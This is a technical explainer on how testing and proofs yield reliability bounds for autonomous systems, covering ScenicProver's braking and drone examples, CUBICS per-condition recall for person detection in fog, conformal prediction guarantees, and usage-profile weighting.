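In the split test, the tool simulated only out-of-domain runs, so all 197 failures are out-of-domain. The printed report gives a single result for all out-of-domain conditions, from motorcycles on dry roads to lorries in snow.

If the failures were spread evenly, each of these conditions would have a failure rate of about 5.4%. Suppose instead that they all fell in one condition that makes up 5% of all runs, perhaps motorcycles in heavy snow, where the estimate can depend on the camera alone. That condition would account for 276 of the 5,519 runs, and 197 of those, about 71%, would fail. The system would have been accurate in all the other runs. The total would still be 5,322 passes and 197 failures, so the bounds would still be 95.59% for the estimate and 94.59% for the car.

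The lower bound allows an overall failure rate of up to 4.41%, so it could still hold if the system failed in every run under a condition that makes up 4.4% of the runs.

Vin and colleagues could probably find out whether the failures cluster without another simulation, by sorting the 3,643 counted out-of-domain runs by weather class and vehicle width. Each group would have a looser bound than the total because it has fewer runs. A group of 276 runs with no failures has a lower bound of 97.5% at 99.9% confidence.

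### A fleet with a different in-domain share

The in-domain share of 35% comes from the program that generates the simulated runs. Vin and colleagues present it as the share in their example and don't claim that 35% of real driving takes place in dry weather behind wide vehicles. If the program generated dry weather and lorries more often, the same car would get a higher figure.

Consider a fleet in a wet city full of motorcycles, where only 10% of runs are in-domain. The bound for the distance estimate becomes

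0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.9334 = 0.940,

or about 94.0%, and the bound for the car falls to about 93.0%. For a fleet with 80% in-domain runs, the bound for the estimate would be 98.7%. Every ten percentage points of in-domain share are worth about 0.67 points in the overall figure.

ScenicProver makes this calculation possible because its report lists both sub-results under the merged figure, with their correctness values (1.00 and 0.93), the assumption that separates them, and the counts behind the tested one. A fleet operator can insert a different share and recompute the total, which would be impossible with the 94.59% alone.

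The calculation assumes that the mix of conditions outside the domain stays the same, which it probably won't for a fleet in another climate. Suppose again that all the failures occur in one snowy condition with a 5% share, and that this condition makes up 20% of another fleet's runs. Then 14.3% of that fleet's runs would fail, and its observed correctness would be 85.7%, even if its in-domain share were still 34%. The operator could not work this out from the printed report, because the 93.34% is itself an average over the weather and traffic in the simulation.

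## An inspection drone: what tests without a failure show about rare conditions

Vin and colleagues' second example using ScenicProver is a simulated drone that inspects a wall in windy weather. As with the car, a proof covers the declared domain and tests cover everything else. But the drone passed every test, in good conditions and bad, which makes it easier to work out how much we can learn from the tests about any one condition.

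### The drone and its contract

The drone flies along the wall while moving closer to it and descending towards a floor. It has two position estimators, one using satellite navigation and the other using visual-inertial odometry, which estimates the drone's movement from camera images and motion sensors. Such odometry can include trained networks, but here both estimators add a modelled error to the true position, so the example tests the verification method rather than a learned component.

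A small component converts both position estimates into clearances from the wall and the floor, and passes on the smaller clearance for each surface. A governor then limits the speed of approach, in metres per second, to the estimated clearance in metres minus 3.2, with a cap of 2 m/s towards the wall and 1.5 m/s towards the floor. At an estimated 4 m from the wall, the drone may approach at up to 0.8 m/s. At 3.2 m it must stop approaching, and any closer it must back away.

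The contract requires the drone to stay more than 1 m from the wall and the floor at all times. It also requires the drone to make progress towards the wall whenever it is at least 5.5 m away, and towards the floor whenever it is at least 5 m above it. Without the progress guarantees, a drone that hovered at its starting point would satisfy the contract. The contract assumes only that the drone starts at least 5.5 m from the wall and 5 m above the floor.

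Three promises define the declared domain, and Vin and colleagues assume all three without a proof or a test.

| Part | Promise | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Position within 0.3 m | Good reception |
| Visual-inertial odometry | Position within 0.3 m | Horizontal wind up to 6 m/s |
| Actuation | The drone moves as commanded, within a tolerance | Crosswind up to 5 m/s, vertical wind up to 2 m/s |

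A run is in-domain only if it meets all of these conditions. A wind of 5 m/s along the wall and 4 m/s across it is within the crosswind limit, but its combined horizontal speed is 6.4 m/s, so the run is out-of-domain.

Lean proofs cover the drone's clearance calculation, its two governors and the step from the parts to the whole drone. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, wrote these proofs in a few minutes. People wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took significant time, although Vin and colleagues consider the two examples similarly complex. The drone's proofs are as trustworthy as the handwritten ones, because ScenicProver generates the theorem statements from the contracts and Lean checks every step. But no proof can establish that real odometry stays within 0.3 m in a wind of 6 m/s.

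### Why the drone may have passed every test

Vin and colleagues simulated 1,738 out-of-domain flights, and the drone met all three guarantees in each of them. This may be because the satellite estimate is never more than 1.5 m off, even with poor reception, and the drone uses the smaller of two clearances. It therefore can't overestimate its distance from the wall by more than 1.5 m, however bad the odometry is.

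Suppose the drone is 1.7 m from the wall. The estimated clearance is then at most 3.2 m, and the governor doesn't allow the drone to get closer. The drone has 0.7 m to spare before it violates the contract, so a position error alone is unlikely to cause a violation. A more plausible cause is wind that pushes the drone faster than it can correct.

The clean record depends heavily on the 1.5 m limit, which is an input to the simulation. Near a tall building, reflected signals can put a real satellite position off by many metres. If the odometry were also wrong in the same direction at the same time, the drone could fly into the wall while both estimates placed it well away from the wall. More flights in this simulator would not reveal that risk, because the simulated satellite error never gets large enough.

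### Two bounds that improve for different reasons

For comparison, Vin and colleagues tested the whole drone for eight hours without dividing the conditions. They ran 1,752 simulations, again with no failures. The formula for tests without a failure gives a lower bound of 0.001^(1/1752), or 99.61%, at 99.9% confidence.

In the divided test, ScenicProver completed 1,738 out-of-domain flights in eight hours. It also drew 1,980 runs that turned out to be in-domain and counted them as passes because of the proof. The weak merge therefore uses 3,718 runs, 53% of them in-domain, and the overall bound is 99.81%.

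The undivided test would have put about 47% of its 1,752 runs, or roughly 820, outside the domain. We can use this split to compare what the two tests show about each group of conditions.

| | Undivided test | Divided test |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-domain runs simulated | About 820 | 1,738 |
| In-domain runs simulated | About 930 | 0 |
| In-domain runs passed by proof | 0 | 1,980 |
| Lower bound, all conditions | 99.61% | 99.81% |
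| Lower bound, out-of-domain | About 99.2% | 99.60% |
| Lower bound, in-domain | About 99.3%, by testing | 100%, if the promises are true |

The overall bound improves because the in-domain runs count as passes and take almost no time. This depends on the proof, which depends in turn on the three promises. Without them, the divided test would have no evidence for 53% of the conditions, and its overall bound would be about 47%.

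The out-of-domain bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the tests, falls from about 0.84% to 0.40% because the drone flew more than twice as many simulated flights in those conditions. This result would still be valid in the simulator if all three promises were false, because it comes directly from simulated flights of the whole drone.

The undivided test has an advantage too, because its roughly 930 in-domain flights give direct evidence, which doesn't depend on trusting a supplier, that the drone works in good conditions. The flights also agree with the proof, whereas the two tests of the braking system gave results that are hard to reconcile.

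A larger declared domain would widen the gap between the two bounds. If it covered 99% of the conditions instead of 53%, the same 1,738 out-of-domain flights would come with about 172,000 automatic passes. The overall bound would be 99.996%, while the bound for the remaining 1% of conditions would still be 99.60%. A buyer who saw only the overall figure might think the drone had been tested far more thoroughly than it was.

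Ray and Thakkar (2026) show in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that the same approach works for ordinary software, using a small safety monitor as an example. Their tool, DiSE, divides a program's inputs into regions, tries to prove what happens in each, and samples from the regions where it finds no proof. In the example, one solver call settles all inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of use. The possible fault lies in the other 0.57%. Random sampling would reach that region about once in 176 draws, so a draw taken directly from it is 176 times as informative.

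DiSE stops when the total uncertainty in the overall figure falls below a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1%, it has to sample the rare region, but with 1% it could stop straight after the proof, because even a program that failed on every input in the rare region would lower the overall figure by only 0.57 percentage points. Stopping there is sensible if only the overall rate matters, but it leaves the rare region untested.

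### A condition with seventeen tests

The drone's out-of-domain bound is itself an average over many conditions. Suppose that poor reception coincides with a strong crosswind in 1% of the out-of-domain runs, or about 0.5% of all runs. About 17 of the 1,738 flights would then have taken place in that condition. With no failures, the lower bound for it is

0.001^(1/17) = 0.666,

or about 67%. The drone could be failing in one of every three such flights, and the tests would not contradict this at 99.9% confidence. Lower failure rates would be very easy to miss. A drone that fails in one such flight in 25 has an even chance of passing all 17.

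Rarer conditions may not come up in the tests. If a condition makes up 0.1% of the out-of-domain runs, there is an 18% chance that none of the 1,738 flights includes it. The out-of-domain bound of 99.60% would then be just as valid, even though no flight had tested that condition.

To find how many failure-free runs a given bound needs, one can solve the same formula for n:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(lower bound), rounded up.

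For a lower bound of 99% at 99.9% confidence, ln(0.001)/ln(0.99) = 687.3, so the condition needs 688 flights without a failure. The next table includes other targets. Its times assume 16.6 seconds per flight, the average in the out-of-domain test.

| Lower bound for the condition | Failure-free runs, 95% confidence | Failure-free runs, 99.9% confidence | Simulation time, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
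| 90% | 29 | 66 | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 299 | 688 | 3.2 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 6,905 | 32 hours |

These times apply only if engineers can set up the rare condition deliberately. If they sample from all out-of-domain conditions instead, they need about 68,800 flights, or 13 days, to get 688 in the rare condition. If they sample from all conditions, inside and outside the domain, they need about 147,000 flights, or four weeks. Declaring a domain therefore reduces the testing somewhat, but aiming the tests at the rare condition reduces it far more.

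Engineers can't add such targeted flights to the 3,718 runs behind the overall figure, because the sample would no longer reflect how often each condition occurs. They would have to calculate a separate bound for the rare condition and weight it by that condition's frequency.

The 688 flights must also all succeed. If one fails, the engineers need 920 flights in total for the same bound. *CORE-RL*, a 2026 paper on testing learned control policies, gives comparable numbers for a less demanding target, a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence. For that target, 45 runs are enough if none fails, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail. An engineer who planned exactly 45 runs and saw one failure could not support the claim, even if the policy actually met the target.

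For very low failure rates, even targeted tests become impractical. Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test drives alone would have to cover millions of miles, and possibly billions, to show how reliably autonomous vehicles avoid deaths and injuries.

### Many rare conditions

Targeted testing works well for one rare condition that engineers have already identified, but it takes far more flights when there are many. If there were 100 out-of-domain conditions, each with a 1% share, 688 flights in each would again add up to 68,800 flights and 13 days. Each bound also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that all 100 are right may be as low as about 90%.

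A more modest aim is to test every identified situation at least once. A University of York project is developing safety tests for autonomous drones in underground mines based on situation coverage, which measures how much of the range of possible situations the tests have reached. The project argues that the usual coverage measures for software often ignore external factors such as dust, noise and people moving about. Situation coverage would show that the inspection drone had never flown in a particular combination of wind and reception, which the 99.60% figure does not. But it cannot replace a bound on the success rate. One successful flight in a situation supports a lower bound of only 0.1% at 99.9% confidence, which rules out little more than a drone that almost always fails there.

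Engineers might hope that the thousands of clean flights in other conditions also count as evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much such evidence might count for an autonomous vehicle that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. Their method starts from a few stated beliefs and takes the least favourable probability distribution consistent with them. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, partly because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The assessor is also 80% confident from the outset that the failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000.

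Under these beliefs, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. Added to 200 failure-free summer scenarios, they raise the confidence that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 from 84.4% to about 89.9%. Further winter scenarios add less and less confidence, because the assessor still isn't sure that the summer and winter failure rates compare as expected.

The drone's flights in moderate wind could not count towards stronger wind in this way. The calculation relies on the new conditions probably being no worse than the old ones, and a strong crosswind with poor reception is probably worse than most of what the drone met in the 1,738 flights. Evidence could more plausibly carry over from strong wind to milder wind. If the drone flew 688 times without a failure in the strongest wind it is likely to meet, an assessor who believed that milder wind was no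 harder could give those flights some weight when assessing the drone in milder wind.

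## Person detection in fog: one recall figure for each condition

The drone's tests gave one bound for everything outside the declared domain, so a condition with only 17 flights could go unnoticed. Engineers can avoid this by keeping a separate result for each condition and calculating the overall figure from those results. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) describes a method for doing this and tries it on a camera network that detects people and vehicles in street scenes.

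### One contract for each condition

CUBICS starts from a few context dimensions, such as weather and time of day, each with a short list of values. Every combination of values is a condition, so rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight conditions. The method assumes the component's failure rate is roughly constant within a condition, so each observation there is like a toss of the same biased coin.

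In CUBICS, an assumption is a probability distribution over the conditions, for example 80% fog and 20% rain, whereas in the braking system's contracts it was a statement that is true or false of a run, such as "the weather is dry". The guarantee is an estimate of how likely the component is to behave safely under each condition. CUBICS has no separate result for inputs outside the declared domain, because the conditions only divide up that domain. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the overall figure leaves out any circumstances that nobody thought to list.

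CUBICS finds the probability of a combination by multiplying the probabilities for each dimension, which is correct only if the dimensions are independent. Fog is probably more common at dawn than at noon. If 1% of driving is in fog and 10% is at dawn or dusk, the product is 0.1%. But if half of all foggy driving is at dawn or dusk, the true share of driving that meets both conditions is 0.5%.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

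CUBICS records each guarantee as an opinion in subjective logic, a calculus for probabilities that rest on limited evidence. An opinion consists of a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u, which add up to 1, plus a base rate a, the probability one would assume without any evidence. After r successes and s failures,

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The 2 gives the prior assumption the weight of two observations. The expected probability of success is b + a × u.

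In fog at dawn or dusk, the network in the experiment detected 5 people and missed 17. These counts give a belief of 5/24 (0.208), a disbelief of 17/24 (0.708), and an uncertainty of 2/24 (0.083). With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability of detecting a person is 0.208 + 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.25.

Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible detection rate is. Its two parameters are r + 2a and s + 2(1 − a), here 6 and 18. With no evidence and a base rate of 0.5, the curve is flat. Each detection shifts it towards 100%, and each miss shifts it towards 0%. After these 22 people, its mean is 25%, and 95% of its area lies between about 10% and 44%.

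That range is a probability statement about the detection rate and depends on starting from a flat curve. The Clopper–Pearson method needs no starting curve, and for 5 successes in 22 trials it gives a lower bound of about 9% at 95% confidence. The uncertainty u depends only on the number of observations, so it would still be 0.083 if the network had detected 20 of the 22 people.

Herd and colleagues tested how much the base rate matters by varying it from 0.1 to 0.9. In clear daytime conditions, with 4,242 persons, the expected probability rose only from 0.6499 to 0.6503. In fog at dawn or dusk, it rose from 0.217 to 0.283.

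The extreme case is a single truck on a foggy night, which the network missed. The formula gives an uncertainty of 0.667 and an expected probability of 0.333. Herd and colleagues prefer this to the 0% that a simple success rate would give, which they consider overconfident. But with no detections the belief is zero, so the whole 0.333 comes from the base rate. With a base rate of 0.9 the result would be 0.60, and with 0.1 it would be 0.07. A conventional analysis need not conclude 0% either. It also shows that almost nothing can be learned from one truck, since one miss in one trial gives a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 95% at 95% confidence.

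### What the pooled figure hides

Herd and colleagues trained the object detector YOLOv12-Large on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 annotated driving images with labels for weather and time of day. They tested it on the 10,000 validation images and counted each annotated person as one trial. Its recall is the share of these people that it detects.

| Condition | Detected | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
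|---|---|---|---|---|
| All persons pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

With a recall of 65%, a car using this network could still notice more than 65% of pedestrians before reaching them, because many of the missed persons are probably far away or half hidden, and a moving car has many successive images in which to detect someone. Recall also leaves out false alarms, where the network reports a person who isn't there.

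If the network had detected the 17 persons it missed in fog at dawn or dusk, the observed recall in that condition would have risen from 23% to 100%, but the pooled recall would have risen by only 17/24,650, or about 0.07 percentage points, from 65.32% to 65.39%.

### Why the weighted figure has 21 times the uncertainty

CUBICS also combines the results for the separate conditions into a weighted overall figure. For persons, its expected value is 0.6532, the same as the pooled recall, because the weights come from the same images as the recall figures. A condition with n of the N persons has a weight of n/N, and if the network detected r of those n, the recall for that condition is r/n. Weight times recall is r/N, and the sum over all conditions is the pooled recall, apart from a negligible effect of the base rates.

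The two figures would differ for a fleet with another usage profile. If fog at dawn or dusk accounted for 5% of persons instead of 0.09%, and recall in every condition stayed the same, the weighted figure would fall to about 63.3%.

The expected values agree, but the weighted figure has an uncertainty of 0.00174, about 21 times the pooled figure's 0.000081. Herd and colleagues attribute the gap to the conditions with little data and to the imprecise estimate of how often each condition occurs. They conclude that the pooled figure's stated uncertainty can be too low.

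The formula for u suggests a simpler explanation. A condition with n persons has an uncertainty of 2/(n + 2) and a weight of n/N. If n is reasonably large, the product is close to 2/N and barely depends on n. With K such conditions, the weighted average of the uncertainties is about 2K/N. The pooled uncertainty is about 2/N, so the weighted average is roughly K times as large, where K is the number of conditions that contain data.

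The published ratios fit this. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors under noise, lists seven weather labels and four time-of-day labels for BDD100K, each set including "undefined", for a total of 28 combinations. Rarer types of object appear in fewer of these combinations. The ratio is 15.2 for bicycles, 21.0 for trucks, 21.4 for persons and 24.6 for cars, the most numerous of the four.

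Sorting the people into 21 large groups at random would therefore give a similar ratio. Fog also contributes little to the ratio. By the same formula, fog at dawn or dusk accounts for about 4% of the overall uncertainty, slightly less than clear daytime does.

The difference is smaller when expressed in standard deviations, which are 0.3 percentage points for the pooled Beta distribution and 1.4 for the weighted one. The larger value would be about right if the estimates for all conditions erred in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the pooled spread better describes the mix of conditions in the dataset. Subjective logic preserves the expected value when it combines opinions in this way, but only approximates the spread. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Approximation of Subjective Logic Operators* (2018) uses Monte Carlo simulations to examine approximations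 of this kind. The factor of 21 is therefore weak evidence that pooling understates the uncertainty. The reason not to pool is that only the separate results show the recall of 0.25 in fog.

### When the condition is uncertain

A car on the road has no label for the weather and has to infer it, so CUBICS divides each observation among the conditions in proportion to their probabilities. If a weather classifier gives fog 80% and rain 20%, and the network misses a person, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a miss to the count for fog and 0.2 to the count for rain. The shares add up to 1, so each observation still counts once in total.

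This rule does not use the outcome as evidence about the weather. Suppose fog and clear weather are equally likely, and the network detects 25% of people in fog and 65% in clear weather. The probability that a miss happened in fog is then 0.75/(0.75 + 0.35), or 68%. CUBICS would still assign half of the miss to each condition. Over many observations, this makes recall in the two conditions look more similar than it is.

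Herd and colleagues' tests don't show how well the sharing works. One test simulated 5,000 operating cycles under eight conditions with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates, with wider curves for the rarer conditions, but the simulation always revealed the true condition. In the BDD100K test, each person counted fully towards the condition on the image's label.

The rule also relies on accurate weather probabilities. In *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization*, Halin, Piérard and colleagues (2024) show two simulated images that look almost identical although their weather settings differ greatly. They trained nine models to predict a probability distribution over weather settings from an image. All nine were overconfident, meaning the true weather fell within the predicted range less often than it should have.

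### What mislabelled images do to a rare condition

To simulate labelling errors, Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-daytime observations into two harder conditions, snow at night and fog at dawn or dusk. The estimate rose moderately in the snowy condition, which already had plenty of data, but even a few wrong labels had a visible effect in the foggy one.

The published counts are enough to calculate how large that effect should be. The following values assume that the moved observations have the usual clear-daytime recall of 65%.

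| Clear-daytime observations moved | Expected recall in fog at dawn or dusk | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| 1% | 0.506 | 0.030 |
| 3% | 0.587 | 0.013 |
| 10% | 0.629 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0.646 | 0.001 |

One percent of the clear-daytime observations is 42 persons, almost twice as many as the foggy condition originally had. A labeller who is right 99% of the time could therefore double the apparent recall in fog. A weather classifier that gives every clear image a 1% probability of fog could do the same, because CUBICS would then add a hundredth of each clear-daytime observation to the foggy count.

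Herd and colleagues write that uncertainty increases as wrong labels accumulate, so mislabelling doesn't lead to falsely precise results. Their formula implies the opposite, because every added observation reduces the uncertainty u. With 10% mislabelling, the foggy condition would have a recall close to that of clear daytime and an uncertainty of less than 0.5%, so an engineer would have no reason to suspect a problem. They also report that realistic errors left the ranking of the conditions unchanged, but by the same calculation, fog would rank above rain at night once about 3% of the clear-daytime observations were mislabelled.

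Rare conditions have so few images that people could check all of their labels by hand, which would catch clear images wrongly labelled as foggy. Finding foggy images among thousands labelled as clear would take much longer, but those mislabelled images hardly affect the clear-daytime figure.

### Twenty-two persons in a few images

The Beta distribution for fog treats the 22 persons as independent trials. Persons in the same image share fog, light and camera, so the network is likely to detect or miss several of them together. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) reports only 13 foggy images in the BDD100K validation set and describes them as too few to be representative. One of these must be the night image with the missed truck, which leaves at most 12 for dawn and dusk.

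Statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the average number of people per image and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same image. If the 22 people appear in five images and the correlation is 0.5, m is 4.4, the divisor is 2.7, and the 22 people provide about as much information as 8 independent ones. The uncertainty would rise from 0.083 to about 0.20, and the standard deviation from 9 to 13 percentage points.

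Herd and colleagues distinguish conditions where recall is clearly too low, which call for a better network, from conditions where recall appears adequate but is highly uncertain, which call for more tests. They put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group, but an estimate of 0.25 hardly fits there when the network reaches 0.65 in clear daytime. If the 22 persons were independent, the probability that the true recall exceeds 50% would be only about 0.5%. With the correction for clusters in the example above, it would be about 7%.

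The most natural reading is that recall in fog is probably poor and the evidence is thin, a combination that neither group describes. Herd and colleagues' proposals to restrict use in such fog or collect more data there still make sense. But an engineer who took the word "adequate" literally might allow the car to drive in fog while testing continued.

### How finely conditions can be split

Even a correct figure for fog at dawn or dusk would be an average that could combine nearby pedestrians, whom the network usually detects, with distant ones it nearly always misses. Herd and colleagues mention dark clothing at night as a possible source of clustered failures, and note that missing a nearby pedestrian matters more than missing a distant one. Engineers could add distance and clothing as dimensions, but each would multiply the number of conditions.

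Ten dimensions with three values each would give 3^10, or 59,049 conditions. The whole validation set contains 24,650 persons, so more than half of the conditions would be empty and their estimates would equal the base rate. To estimate a recall of about 65% to within 5 percentage points, engineers need roughly 350 independent persons per condition, or more than 20 million in total. Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical or factored models. Such a model might estimate the effects of fog and night separately and combine them, instead of estimating recall on foggy nights directly. It would need far less data, but it would be wrong about foggy nights if fog and darkness together lowered recall much more than their separate effects combined.

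Taken to its limit, splitting would give a separate guarantee for every input. Statisticians have studied whether this is possible in conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn a model's output into a range with a guaranteed success rate. For the distance estimator, engineers could take 999 images with known distances, sort the estimator's errors by size, and use the 950th smallest as the margin. If it is 2 m, they report every later estimate as "plus or minus 2 m", and the true distance will lie in this range with a probability of at least 95%. The guarantee holds for any network and any distribution of images, as long as the new images come from the same source as the 999.

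The 95% is again an average over all inputs. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a predictor that is wrong for 5% of people overall, but for 10% of men and 0% of women. He also proved that, without assumptions about the distribution, no useful method can guarantee a success rate for practically every individual input. If inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input has a positive probability of recurring, a method that guaranteed 95% for each input would have to give an infinitely long range for a number with a probability of at least 95%. For a choice among ten object classes, it would have to name at least 9.5 of them on average.

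The reason is that the data can't rule out an unexpected distance at one particular input. A second world could be identical to ours except for a tiny set of images, including the car's current one, where the distances are completely different. The 999 calibration images almost certainly include none from that set, so they look the same in both worlds. A method that has to succeed in both must give a range wide enough for any distance. Engineers can avoid this by assuming that errors change smoothly between similar images, but then the guarantee depends on that assumption. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating a conditional mean or median.

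In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) asked whether a more modest guarantee is possible, one of 95% for every group that makes up at least a given share of all inputs. A crude method is to require a higher success rate overall. For groups with a share of at least 10%, an overall rate of 99.5% is enough, because even if all the failures fell in a group with exactly that share, its failure rate would be 0.5/10, or 5%. They proved that essentially no method does better, because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of inputs that nobody would name. For fog at dawn or dusk, which accounts for 0.09% of persons, the crude method would require an overall failure rate of at most about 1 in 22,000.

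Barber and colleagues show that a guarantee over all images similar to the current one also fails if the family of possible groups is too rich for the amount of data. When similarity is ordinary distance between lists of d numbers, only the crude method can provide a closely related guarantee if d is at least 2n + 1, where n is the number of data points. A colour image of 1024 × 1024 pixels has about 3.1 million numbers, so even 10,000 images would be far too few. This result applies to raw pixel distances, whereas a short list of weather labels is a much simpler family of groups.

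### Guarantees for groups fixed in advance

Useful guarantees are possible if engineers name the groups before they see the data. Vovk proved that determining the margin separately in each group is enough. The distance estimator would then have one margin for clear weather and a larger one for fog. For a 95% guarantee, each group needs at least 19 calibration images, because with fewer the margin is infinite. With 22 foggy images, the margin would be the largest error, so a single bad estimate could make it very wide.

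In this method, the groups can't overlap, so engineers who want to account for both weather and time of day have to calibrate each combination separately. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) describes a method that allows overlapping groups. It fits a margin that is a sum of contributions, for example 2 m for fog plus 0.5 m for dawn, and guarantees at least 95% for fog as a whole and for dawn as a whole. With the BDD100K labels, this means 7 + 4 = 11 groups instead of 28 combinations. With ten dimensions of three values each, it means 30 groups instead of 59,049 combinations.

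The method can be more cautious than necessary in rare groups. If the errors vary continuously, the success rate in a group exceeds 95% by at most

number of groups / ((n + 1) × share of the group).

With 11 groups and 10,000 calibration images, the success rate for a group with a 40% share exceeds 95% by at most 0.3 percentage points. For fog, with 13 images in 10,000, the formula gives a maximum excess of about 85 points, which sets no limit because the success rate can't go above 100%. The guarantee of at least 95% still applies in fog, but the margin might be too wide to be much use to the braking system.

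The 95% also averages over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. With only 13 foggy images, an unlucky set could produce a margin too small for most foggy images, and the guarantee would still be correct. With a Clopper–Pearson bound, by contrast, the confidence level limits how often the data produce a wrong bound.

For a person detector, a separate margin for fog would mean a lower detection threshold, so the network reports a person on weaker evidence. It would find more people in fog but also raise more false alarms, and it still couldn't detect a person who left no trace in the image. The car would also have to detect that it is in fog.

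Separate guarantees for fog and dawn don't imply a guarantee for fog at dawn. Suppose a fifth of all foggy images come from dawn, and the true distance lies within the margin in 75% of those and 100% of the other foggy images. The success rate for fog is then 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 100% = 95%, which is the promised rate. To get a guarantee for fog at dawn, the engineers would have to define it as a separate group and collect enough images of it.

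## Usage profiles: weights that are estimated, uncertain or wrong

Engineers need to know how often each condition occurs before they can calculate an overall figure, however they divide up the conditions. In the fog experiment, these weights came from the test images, and in the braking example, they came from the program that generated the runs. Neither source shows how often a particular fleet drives in fog or snow.

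Software engineers have dealt with the same problem for decades. John Musa described operational profiles in a 1993 article, and in later slides he defined one as the complete set of a product's functions with their probabilities of occurrence (Musa, 1999). In his example of a telephone system, answered voice calls without a pager make up 18% of operations, unanswered ones 17%, fax calls 15%, and other functions the remaining half.

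A telephone company can count such operations in its logs. A camera network has only one function, classifying the images it receives, so its profile has to describe those images instead.

### A weight for every cell

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) aim to estimate the probability that a trained classifier mislabels the next input it receives in use. They divide the inputs far more finely than "fog" or "rain". Their running example is a network that classifies points in the unit square.

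They first measure the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, which is 0.004013. They then cut the square into 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells with sides of 0.004, slightly shorter than that distance, so that all points in a cell should have the same correct label.

The next step is to estimate how often each cell occurs in use. Zhao and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every collected data point and adds the curves up. The height of the result at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, is the cell's weight. They then draw random points inside each cell and count how many the network mislabels. The overall figure is the familiar weighted sum:

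failure probability = sum over all cells of (weight of the cell × failure rate in the cell).

Counting mistakes requires a correct label for each cell. If all the data points in a cell share a label, the method uses that label. If their labels conflict, it counts the network as always failing there. If the cell is empty, it treats the network's own majority prediction as correct.

In its basic form, this procedure is impossible for images, because even eight dimensions with 250 steps each would give about 1.5 × 10^19 cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each image into a few numbers, and divide up the compressed space. They use 8 numbers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 16 for CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). They test only the most heavily used cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10, by making small changes to the pixels of images from each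 cell.

| Data | Error on the ordinary test set | Failure rate, all cells weighted equally | Failure rate, cells weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

The last two columns use the same network and cells and differ only in the weights. For MNIST, weighting by use cuts the failure rate to about a third, so the network must fail less often in the cells that occur most. For the square, weighting by use raises the rate, because the busiest area is near the boundary between the classes, where most mistakes happen. For CIFAR10, the weights make almost no difference.

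The MNIST weights come from the dataset, so 3.65% is the figure for a user whose digits resemble that collection. The figure for a post office might be very different. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset often doesn't represent actual use, partly because developers collect balanced training data so that the network learns every class. They suggest fitting the profile to records from earlier products or to simulations, and having experts correct it. These records need no labels, so they take much less work to prepare than test data.

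For high-dimensional inputs, Zhao and colleagues propose testing the most-used cells until they cover, for example, 99% of use, and assigning the remaining cells either the worst possible failure rate (100%) or the average rate of the tested cells. This choice can affect the overall figure more than the test results do. If the tested cells fail at a rate of 0.5%, the overall figure is about 1.5% with the worst case and 0.5% with the average. The MNIST result is a reason to distrust the average, because the less-used cells failed more often in that case.

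### Mistakes that the cells can hide

The method assumes that the data are representative of actual use. If the test points are too, the ordinary test error and the weighted sum estimate the same probability. For the square, however, the test error is 1.80% and the weighted sum is 0.49%. On two other artificial datasets, Zhao and colleagues found a test error of 8.00% and a weighted sum of 0.83% with sparse data, and 0.79% and 0.52% with dense data.

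They take the low cell figures as a sign that the networks are robust, meaning that small changes to an input seldom change the prediction. The rule for empty cells may also lower the figures. If the network mislabels 90% of the points in an empty cell, its majority prediction is wrong, and the method counts the 10% of correct predictions as the mistakes. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which fits the larger gap. Small test sets could also explain part of the gap.

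Zhao and colleagues call the rule a strong assumption in regions where a network performs worse than random guessing, and suggest that people might have to label them. But these regions would be hard to find, because the method makes them look reliable. This is a particular problem for rare conditions, which are the most likely to have empty cells.

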